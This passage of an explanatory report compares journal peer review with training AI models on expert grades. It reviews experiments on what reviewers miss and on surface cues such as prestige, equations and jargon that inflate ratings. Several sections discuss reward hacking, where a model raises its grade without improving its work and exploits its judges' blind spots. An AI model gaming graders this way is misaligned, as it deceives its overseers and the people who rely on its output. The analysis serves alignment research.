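# Academic peer review as a precedent for training AI models against expert judges

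## How peer review works and how models are trained on expert grades

In peer review, independent experts assess research before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. More than 65,000 English-language journals use it in some form, and researchers spend about 68.5 million hours a year on it, according to figures in *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review* (2020), a survey of 322 journal editors. To publish, researchers must satisfy a few specialists who read the finished manuscript but see little of the work behind it.

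Developers now train AI models under a similar arrangement. Experts grade a model's answers or write criteria for grading them, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what earned high grades. Peer review is much older, and hoaxers, fraudsters and honest researchers who drew wrong conclusions from their own statistics have all got bad work through it. These cases give some basis for guessing how models will respond to the same kind of pressure to satisfy expert judges, provided the two processes are alike in the relevant ways.

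### From submission to decision

A manuscript goes first to an editor, who may reject it without sending it to reviewers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) states in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that a journal has no duty to send a submission to reviewers or to follow their advice if it does. Editors also consider things unrelated to quality, such as whether the topic suits the journal. Springer Nature explains in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that at its Nature Portfolio journals, a paper that passes this screening typically goes to two or three reviewers, whom the editor picks to cover different parts of the method and the conclusions.

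Reviewers, also called referees, mostly work alone. Only 2% of the editors in the 2020 survey said their journal encouraged reviewers to talk to one another, and 6% said it encouraged dialogue between reviewers and authors. At 57% of the journals, reviewers knew who the authors were but authors didn't know who the reviewers were, and at 36% neither knew who the other was.

Each reviewer writes comments for the authors, private comments for the editor, and a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* (Schulte, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) advises reviewers to recommend rejection only for major errors that revision is unlikely to repair, such as a study design that cannot answer the study's question. Most other faults lead to a request for changes. The authors revise the paper, the reviewers often read it again, and the editor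 decides.

Revision improves papers, but it also shows authors exactly which objections they must answer to be accepted. By the time a reviewer reads a study, the authors have already collected the data, so much of what they can still change is the analysis and the description. Schulte and colleagues note that the fixable flaws in a study's design are generally flaws in how the authors describe it. An author can respond to a good criticism by doing better science or by writing a better account of the same science, and the reviewer sees only the account.

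A reviewer normally receives the text, tables, figures and perhaps a supplement, but not the raw data, the computer code or the analyses the authors tried and dropped, and does not see the laboratory. Because journals rarely require data and code, Schulte and colleagues conclude that reviewers cannot vouch that the authors' software did what the methods section describes. In *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review*, 12% of editors reported that their journal required authors to post data to a trusted repository, and 7% reported the same for code. Even those policies concerned what happens after publication. About a fifth of the journals approached for the survey responded, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but nothing suggests that the typical journal is much stricter.

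Of 210 editors who took a clear position, 95% would support a reviewer's request for raw data, but few at journals without mandatory sharing would make providing it a condition of acceptance. Reviewers seldom make such requests. In interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* (2025), most participants with reviewing experience had not asked for data or code where the conference did not require it, and one saw no reason to ask for what the conference had not.

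Some medical journals, however, ask for an independent biostatistician to analyse the trial data before they accept a paper, according to the ICMJE. Also, 8% of the surveyed editors accepted registered reports, which are papers whose question and method reviewers approve before the results exist. Data sharing alone would not reveal dropped analyses, because an author who ran twenty comparisons and reported only one can still post a flawless dataset.

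### From answer to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method for training on human judgement, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors as graders, whose judgements it would turn into a training reward. They wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate these. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, they ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst.

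Those rankings went into a reward model, a separate model that predicts human judgements. It assigns each answer *x* a number *r(x)*, and in the usual formulation the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the reward model *r* gives two answers equal scores, the grader should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if the scores differ by 2, the grader should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Developers fit *r* to the recorded comparisons and then use it in place of the human graders. In the last stage of training, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts that no human had labeled. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

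The procedure worked well by the standards of 2022. Graders preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, a clear case of human judgement reducing an error. Ouyang and colleagues also said that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

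A rubric is another way to turn judgement into reward. An expert lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain or avoid and gives each item a weight. A grader, often another language model, then marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*x*), where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i* and *c*ᵢ(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* meets it and 0 otherwise. Once the expert has written the list, the model may train against it many times. "Expert-graded reward" covers direct grades from experts, reward models fitted to those grades, and rubrics that experts wrote.

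Experts are slow and expensive, so developers mostly avoid using them where a machine can check the answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, AI researcher Jason Wei notes that a sudoku takes many trials to solve but almost none to check, and he treats such tasks as especially important for reinforcement learning. Developers can also run a program against tests or a formal proof through a proof checker. They have no such test for a research proposal, a literature review or a differential diagnosis, and a contractor without training in the field cannot tell whether one is sound or merely well written. Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project and later moved to Anthropic, calls the difficult cases "hard fuzzy tasks" in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports that his team made little progress on them, although they took up much of its 2025 research on supervising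 models whose output people struggle to judge.

Training on expert grades resembles peer review in that the judge sees a product and has to infer the work behind it. But an author gets only a handful of verdicts a year and has reasons besides acceptance to be right, since colleagues may build on the result and a retraction can end a career. A model in this stage of training gets thousands of verdicts, and little shapes it besides the reward and the penalty that developers commonly add for drifting too far from the starting model. The model should therefore adapt to its judges faster and more thoroughly than any author does. A developer can also show graders a log of every failed attempt and every tool the model used, which is more access than any journal has to a laboratory, though graders may not have time to read it.

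### Score and quality

Let *q(x)* be the true quality of a piece of work *x*: whether its claims are correct, its evidence real and its reasoning sound. Let *s(x)* be the score that a grader or reviewer gives it, on the same scale. The gap is

g(x) = s(x) − q(x).

An expert is needed because nobody can compute quality, *q*, directly. Training raises the average score, *s*, and since *s = q + g*, it can do so by raising quality or by widening the gap, *g*. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the score without improving the work, or while making it worse. The same gap appears in peer review as a false acceptance, when a journal accepts work that is wrong.

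Selecting work by a noisy judge's grades still helps, though less than selecting by accurate ones. Suppose that quality *q* and gap *g* vary independently around zero, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then a piece of work that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and picking the higher score still picks the better work on average. If the spreads differ, the expected quality is the score multiplied by σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_g²), where σ_q² and σ_g² are the variances of *q* and *g*.

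Problems start when independence fails. If confident prose raises scores whether or not the content is right, an author or a model can write more confidently, and selection then makes *g* grow. This is the serious version of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The law is often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For example, citation counts became a less reliable sign of influence once careers depended on them.

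### Is judging easier than producing?

Much of the hope for expert-graded training rests on the idea that people can recognise good work they could not have made, or could have made only with far more effort. Leike stated this idea in a well-known essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), while he was at OpenAI. He argued that if evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI assistance can supervise models about as clever as their assistants, and can delegate even AI safety research. His examples include football, where a spectator can see who is winning, and smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build.

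Academic review is one of Leike's examples. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. When the conference sent some papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time and on whether it deserved a featured talk 94% of the time. Leike considers this agreement remarkable, given that reviewing a paper takes about a hundredth of the effort of writing it.

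The percentages make the process look more consistent than it is. They match the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), in which two committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. The reviewers' decisions were therefore better than chance, but roughly half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. The 94% figure is even weaker evidence of consistency. Featured papers are so rare that two committees choosing at random would also agree on nearly all the rest, and the real committees did only 8% better than chance. About 89% of the papers that one committee chose to feature were not among the other's choices.

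Agreement between committees is also the wrong quantity to measure. It shows how well one score *s* predicts another, and two committees that both lack the raw data can agree perfectly on a paper with invented data. Leike partly concedes this when he limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

The main reply to Leike is that people think checking is easy largely because they look at tasks that they, or a market, selected for being easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check, but the class they have in mind, NP, contains by definition only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. On this view, reviewing looks easy because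 nobody requires reviewers to catch every flaw. A reviewer has to search everywhere to find a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in one well-chosen place.

Defenders answer that delegation doesn't require certainty, because a decent chance of catching bad work deters much of it, and a judge can send back anything too obscure to follow. Once somebody has found a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, so AI critics could do the searching. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike cites some evidence for this from an experiment in which people with a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people without them.

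This answer works well for flaws that are in the text but hard to spot. It helps much less with flaws that the text doesn't reveal, because no critic can recompute a result from data that nobody supplied, and peer reviewers have mostly been in that position. Leike himself grants that work made to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, that reviewing code without running it could be harder than rewriting it, and that optimising hard enough against any proxy for good research will produce research that is compelling but wrong. He thinks such proxies remain useful for a while. In *Alignment is not solved* he suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard enough to hack, which assumes that somebody notices the hacks.

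The comparison of 1,000 hours with 12 has a further weakness. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of producing a plausible paper roughly filtered out people who lacked the skill or the seriousness. Twelve hours of review sufficed partly because a thousand hours of work had come first. AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible work far more than the effort of checking it. Ma also points out that reviewers can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract and their knowledge of the field, but to judge validity they must trace each claim back through the evidence and assumptions, which a paper's prose tends to hide. If graders cut back on effort, they will probably check validity less thoroughly.

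### Fewer errors, or different ones

Expert judgement still has value. Reviewers catch some errors, though experiments with planted mistakes show that they miss many, and training InstructGPT on human grades roughly halved one kind of fabrication. It is unclear whether pressure to satisfy experts only reduces errors or also moves them to places experts don't check.

Two mechanisms could change the mix of errors that remain. The first is filtering. If judges have a blind spot, a kind of error they miss far more often than others, that error will make up a larger share of the flawed work that gets through, even if the submissions stay the same. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reviewers handle 100 flawed manuscripts, 50 with a faulty statistical test and 50 with invented data, and catch 80% of the faulty tests but only 10% of the invented data. Ten manuscripts with faulty tests and 45 with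 invented data get through. Invented data now accounts for more than four fifths of the flawed manuscripts, up from half, although there are fewer such manuscripts than before.

Adaptation happens when the submissions change too. Suppose authors learn what gets through, and the next 100 flawed manuscripts contain 20 faulty tests and 80 inventions. The same reviewers now pass 4 of the faulty tests and 72 of the inventions. Flawed papers in print rise from 55 to 76, although the reviewers are no worse at their job. The editor, who knows only about the flaws that reviewers catch, would see the count fall from 45 to 24 and could reasonably conclude that authors had become more careful.

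## What reviewers catch when errors are planted in a paper

An editor can measure what reviewers miss by sending them a paper whose faults the editor already knows. Medical journals have done this several times since the 1990s, either by adding errors to a sound manuscript or by writing a flawed one. These experiments test only how well reviewers filter out errors, because the errors stay fixed and nobody has learned to put them where reviewers don't look. They are also a fairly easy test, because an experimenter can plant errors only in the manuscript, where a careful reader could in principle find them.

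### The BMJ experiments

The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran the best documented of these experiments, mainly to find out whether training improves reviewers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that about 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part, just under half of those the team considered. The team took three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-study package based on it, and a control group got neither. The team sent out the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

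In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the results for 607 participants by type of error. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Including the minor errors did not change the trial's results.

The number of errors caught varied widely between reviewers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the lowest mean. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error independently, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently much more thorough than others, or at least wrote down much more. Nearly a quarter reported at most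 one major error, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026), which examines whether AI models could do some of this checking.

Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them try harder or less hard. Some searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers concluded that the work must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and searched more carefully for errors. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later averages probably overstate slightly how many errors reviewers catch.

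An earlier BMJ experiment gave a similar result with reviewers who thought they were doing an ordinary review. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded spotted a median of two weaknesses. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

Reviewers may do worse when a report contains many small contradictions. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

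### Some errors attract far more attention

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so that treatment is the only important difference between the groups. If the assignment is biased, the comparison may be worthless. Biased randomisation was the error BMJ reviewers found most often in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to detect most major errors, particularly those concerning a study's context.

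The difference probably arises because randomisation has its own place in the methods section, and anyone who has taken a course on appraising trials has learned to look there. But to judge context, a reviewer has to compare the paper with other research, and the paper itself may show no sign of a problem.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) allows a finer comparison, though it used no planted errors. The researchers collected 119 reports of randomised trials as first submitted to 24 medical journals, along with their first-round reviews. Pairs of experts in systematic reviewing then judged each manuscript on nine points and settled disagreements by discussion. Eight points came from CONSORT, a guideline on what a trial report must include. An expert could mark one of these as incomplete only if the gap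 would really hinder somebody using the trial in a systematic review. The ninth was whether the authors had changed the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, after registering the trial.

The study also recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one manuscript with a checklist tool called COBPeer. The table compares them with the journals' usual reviewers. A "catch" is a concern about a point the experts also found deficient, and a "false alarm" is one about a point the experts found adequate.

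| Point checked | Deficient manuscripts, of 119 | Usual review: catches | Usual review: false alarms | Checklist: catches | Checklist: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of outcomes | 58 | 28% | 43% | 95% | 57% |
| Method of randomisation | 38 | 34% | 23% | 76% | 15% |
| Allocation concealment | 62 | 8% | 12% | 82% | 28% |
| Blinding | 51 | 20% | 16% | 57% | 24% |
| Numbers entering, leaving and analysed | 39 | 18% | 21% | 92% | 79% |
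| Results for each outcome | 48 | 33% | 35% | 94% | 44% |
| Harms | 71 | 10% | 25% | 97% | 92% |
| Trial registration | 18 | 11% | 12% | 89% | 5% |
| Switched primary outcome | 36 | 11% | 2% | 61% | 23% |

Ordinary reviewers again caught problems with randomisation more often than most other faults. Allocation concealment, which is closely tied to randomisation, means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get, so that they can't steer particular patients into a particular group. Noticing that a report doesn't mention it takes no special skill, yet reviewers caught the omission in 8% of the deficient manuscripts, compared with 34% for randomisation. They seem to miss it more because they aren't in the habit of checking for it than because it is hard to spot.

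Reviewers also raised randomisation fairly often when the experts saw nothing wrong with the description. The higher catch rate is therefore partly due to how often reviewers mention randomisation. Counting only the caught errors would have hidden this, and the BMJ experiments could not have shown it because every paper in them contained errors.

### False alarms

Across all nine points, reviewers in usual review raised concerns about 19% of the deficient items and 20% of the adequate ones, so a concern gave the editor essentially no information about whether an item was deficient. On average, they classified 5.03 of the nine points correctly per manuscript. A reviewer who never raised a concern would have scored 5.46, since most items were adequate.

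That comparison is too harsh on the reviewers. Nobody had asked them to check these nine points, and they had other things to judge, such as whether the treatment was worth testing. A reviewer may also reasonably want more detail about an outcome than a systematic reviewer needs, and the study counts this as a false alarm. All 119 papers were eventually published, so the sample excludes manuscripts that were rejected because reviewers objected to poor reporting, which may lower the catch rate. However, the figures already include the benefit of having several readers, because the study pooled reports from an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript and counted a point as caught if any of them raised it.

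The early-career researchers did better overall, classifying 6.39 points correctly. They caught 84% of the deficient items but wrongly flagged 37% of the adequate ones. On harms, meaning side effects and other damage to patients, they marked 97% of the deficient manuscripts as incomplete, but also 92% of the adequate ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. The results were similar for the numbers of patients entering, leaving and analysed.

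Part of the reason is the tool's strict rule that a single missing detail made a whole point incomplete. The researchers also found some points difficult. In the training module, they gave fully correct answers 41% of the time on harms and 32% on patient numbers. They got everything right on trial registration, and in the real test the checklist caught 89% of registration deficiencies and raised false alarms on only 5% of adequate manuscripts.

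A rubric for grading AI answers can go wrong in the same way as the harms item. A criterion that the grader marks as unmet in nearly every answer lowers all the scores but hardly affects which answer wins.

### Switched primary outcomes

A trial can measure many outcomes, and some of them will look favourable by luck. Researchers therefore name a primary outcome in a public registry, ideally before the trial starts. If the primary outcome in the published paper is different, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose it because its result was favourable.

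In Chauvin and colleagues' sample, 36 of the 119 manuscripts had switched outcomes. The definition was broad enough to include changes to how or when the authors measured the outcome, so some of these switches may have been innocent. Usual review caught 4 of the 36 and raised the issue in only 2 of the other 83 manuscripts, a very different pattern from the one for missing details. Reviewers were therefore right in four of the six cases where they reported a switch, but that ratio is very uncertain because the numbers are so small.

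The likely explanation is that hardly any reviewers checked the registry. A manuscript with a switched outcome can be clear, complete and consistent, and the evidence of the switch is in a registry on another website. The tool required the early-career researchers to open the registry, and they caught 22 of the 36. They also wrongly reported a switch in 19 manuscripts, so an editor would still have to check each report by comparing two short descriptions, which wouldn't take long.

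The information needed to catch a switch was public, and people who had never reviewed a trial caught most switches once someone told them where to look. Of all the errors in these studies, this one gives the best reason to think that some blind spots are easy to remove, but it also shows that experience as a reviewer does not remove them.

### Training reviewers

The BMJ's workshop and self-study package covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Trained reviewers therefore found roughly one more of the nine errors than the control group did. Ratings of the reviews' overall quality rose less. The self-taught group scored 0.29 points above the control group on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that Schroter and colleagues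 had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

By the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how each reviewer did at the start. The trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors on average, slightly more than before, while the control group rose to 2.71. These averages don't really support the idea that the trained reviewers forgot what they had learned. The third paper may have been easier, or the untrained reviewers may have improved with practice.

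Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. The trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgement or only made them harsher, because all the papers deserved rejection.

About four fifths of the workshop group, and a similar share of the self-taught group, expected the training to improve their reviews. Reviewers' confidence in a short course is apparently poor evidence that it works.

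Later reviews of the evidence also found little evidence that training reviewers helps. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials, including the BMJ's, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no effect of training on the quality of reports, though the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten relevant studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference. COBPeer's larger effect probably came from requiring people to answer every checklist item and giving them no other task. That approach works only for faults already on the checklist.

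### Do reviewers stop once they have seen enough?

Counting errors may underestimate reviewers. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was a reviewer in the BMJ's eight-error experiment and described her review in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She told the BMJ that the paper had fatal flaws, listed three and offered a fuller list, which the journal never requested. She suspects that many colleagues would likewise "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to work. In her view, the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement.

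Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their own reviewers may have stopped in this way. If many did, the average of about three errors out of nine is a minimum for what they could have found, and the better measure is whether they recommended rejection, which is what the editor most needed from them. Reviewers did much better by that measure. On the first paper, 70% of those who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later left. About three quarters of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting each of the other two papers.

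At least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper. Their low counts are harder to excuse, because a reviewer who wants a paper revised has every reason to list what needs fixing. If early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, these reviewers should have listed more errors than those who recommended rejection, but they listed fewer.

William Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern in 1998 when they sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a paper on an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with ten major errors and thirteen minor ones. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revision 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%. About two thirds of all the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, though Greenhalgh considers this kind of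 judgement the real work of reviewing.

So her objection explains some of the low counts among reviewers who rejected a paper, but not the low counts among those who would have let it through. We don't know how many more flaws the first group could have named, because nobody running these experiments asked them afterwards. A journal could find out with little effort by asking reviewers for a full list of flaws, as Greenhalgh suggested.

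The flaws a reviewer doesn't list may not matter for a single decision, because rejecting the paper keeps all of its flaws out of the journal. Similarly, a grader who gives an AI answer one overall score can mark it low after finding one fatal error, without looking for others. But authors can revise a rejected paper and send it to another journal. If they fix the three flaws that a reviewer named, six remain, and the three they fixed are probably the conspicuous ones, such as biased randomisation, that would have led the next reviewers to reject the paper too.

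## What makes reviewers judge the same work more favourably

Reviewers who miss a fault in one paper may catch the same fault in another. To find out why, a researcher can send several reviewers versions of the same work that differ in only one feature. If that feature doesn't affect whether the work is correct but the reviewers' opinions still change with it, it is a surface cue, and an author can use it to win approval without improving the work.

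### Results that reviewers expect

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal to assess a write-up of an invented experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Behaviourists favoured rewarding children for classroom work, while critics argued that children lose interest in an activity once the rewards stop. Some reviewers read results that favoured behaviourism, and others read results against it, which Mahoney produced by swapping the labels and data of two curves. Another group saw no results, and the rest saw ambiguous results with a discussion that leaned one way or the other.

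The methods section was the same in every version and accidentally contained an error. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results then reported data for twelve. The table shows the ratings given by the 67 reviewers who replied, on a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject and 6 means accept unchanged.

| Version of the paper | Rating of methods | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed the error |
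|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results go against it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion favours behaviourism | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion goes against it | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw welcome results, so unwelcome results seem to have hurt the paper more than welcome results helped it. Among reviewers who saw clear results, ratings of the methods had a correlation of 0.94 with recommendations. The methods were identical, so reviewers may have formed an overall opinion and then rated the parts to match it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

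The difference in how many reviewers noticed the error is the most interesting result but also the weakest. Three of 12 reviewers noticed it in one group and 10 of 14 in the other, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more reviewer in the first group had noticed it. Reviewers of the ambiguous versions don't fit the pattern, because they noticed the error more often when the discussion supported their view.

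Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2008 and 2009. They invented a randomised trial, planted errors in it, and wrote one version with a positive finding and another with no difference between treatments. The trial met the CONSORT reporting guideline, according to BioMed Central's *Publication bias* (2009), which reported from a congress on peer review. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary for science editors, 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version, and those who received the positive version were more likely to recommend it. According to figures quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, and scored the identical methods sections 7.53 in the no-difference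 version and 8.24 in the positive one.

Reviewers caught few errors with either finding, which is consistent with the BMJ's experiments. But changing only the finding roughly halved the number of errors they caught, so whether reviewers miss an error can depend on the paper's conclusion as well as on the kind of error. Reviewers probably look harder for errors when they doubt the conclusion than when they like it.

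The preference for positive results is not always this strong. Malte Elson and two colleagues slipped a made-up abstract into the submissions to a 2015 psychology conference. Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that 127 reviewers scored the version with a statistically significant result about one point higher out of ten, which Elson's team thought too little to affect acceptance rates much. The reviewers belonged to a group unusually alert to this bias, but they had only 300 words to judge by, which should have given the result more weight. *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, a study of real submissions, found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative results, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

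### Famous and unknown authors

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports what happened when a finance journal invited some 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper submitted by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same institute. Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations at the time, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The journal's editor was part of the research team. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted an invitation that named no author. Each then received a manuscript showing Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

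When the manuscript carried only Inoua's name, 65% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 23% when it carried Smith's. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 59% wanted to accept the paper outright or after minor changes, compared with 10% of those who saw Inoua's. Papers that get past the first round at this journal have a 93% chance of publication, so differences this large could easily determine whether a paper is published.

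The name reviewers saw also affected judgements they could have based on the text alone. About a fifth of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with more than a third of those who saw no name and nearly three fifths of those who saw Smith's. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers assumed, consciously or not, that a laureate's paper was good. Reviewers are unlikely to have been flattering Smith, because the reviews were anonymous and few reviewers can have known him personally.

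The experiment used a single paper, and the reviewers knew they were in a study, though not what it was testing. The size of the effect may well differ for a paper whose quality is more obvious. An unknown author's disadvantage may also be smaller in practice than in these figures. When the invitation included Inoua's name, the reviewers who accepted it were milder than those who accepted an anonymous invitation, and the disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

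### Technical decoration

Results and reputations have some connection with quality, but *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a feature that should have counted against the work, an irrelevant equation. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by equations. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and showed them two real abstracts, one on food sharing among foragers and the other on the job prospects of former prisoners. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

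On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. The effect varied with the field of their degree:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

We can conclude almost nothing from the figure for medicine, which comes from 16 people. The difference between the two largest groups is more reliable, and it is a problem for peer review because the abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, where a journal would more naturally ask a social scientist than a physicist to review them. Knowing mathematics helped people more than knowing the subject of the abstracts. Experience of reading research didn't help, since the equation raised ratings at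 least as much among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

Eriksson did not test participants' mathematical ability, so something else about people who choose scientific degrees could explain the difference. Only 12% of his participants had a doctorate, and probably few were practising reviewers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

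Much more evidence exists on a similar cue, irrelevant neuroscience. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Some of each kind also mentioned brain scans or brain regions in a way that added nothing to the reasoning. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, and the version with neuroscience added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

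Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and, despite their class, to the students, but not to the experts. It made the experts like good explanations less.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from some who had not finished school to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect on lay readers, though its size varied considerably between experiments. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of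 neuroscience explanations*, a follow-up by Weisberg and two colleagues, found that length and neuroscience each raised ratings separately, so explanations with added neuroscience were not rated higher just because they were longer.

*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes an argument more convincing. In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, the picture made little or no difference. A plausible cue may not work, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of Eriksson's equation result until someone repeats the experiment.

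Väth and colleagues' experts resisted irrelevant jargon, but they were no better than other participants at telling a real explanation from a restatement. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, and the gap did not grow reliably with expertise. Some academics with years of experience gave restatements 2 or 3 points. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy, who separated the two more clearly, rating good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Väth and colleagues had only 84 participants with a doctorate or higher position in neuroscience or a related field, and ratings varied a great deal between explanations, so their null finding is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Still, seeing through irrelevant jargon and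 noticing that an argument is empty are evidently separate skills, and a grader may have one without the other.

### Which cues work on experts

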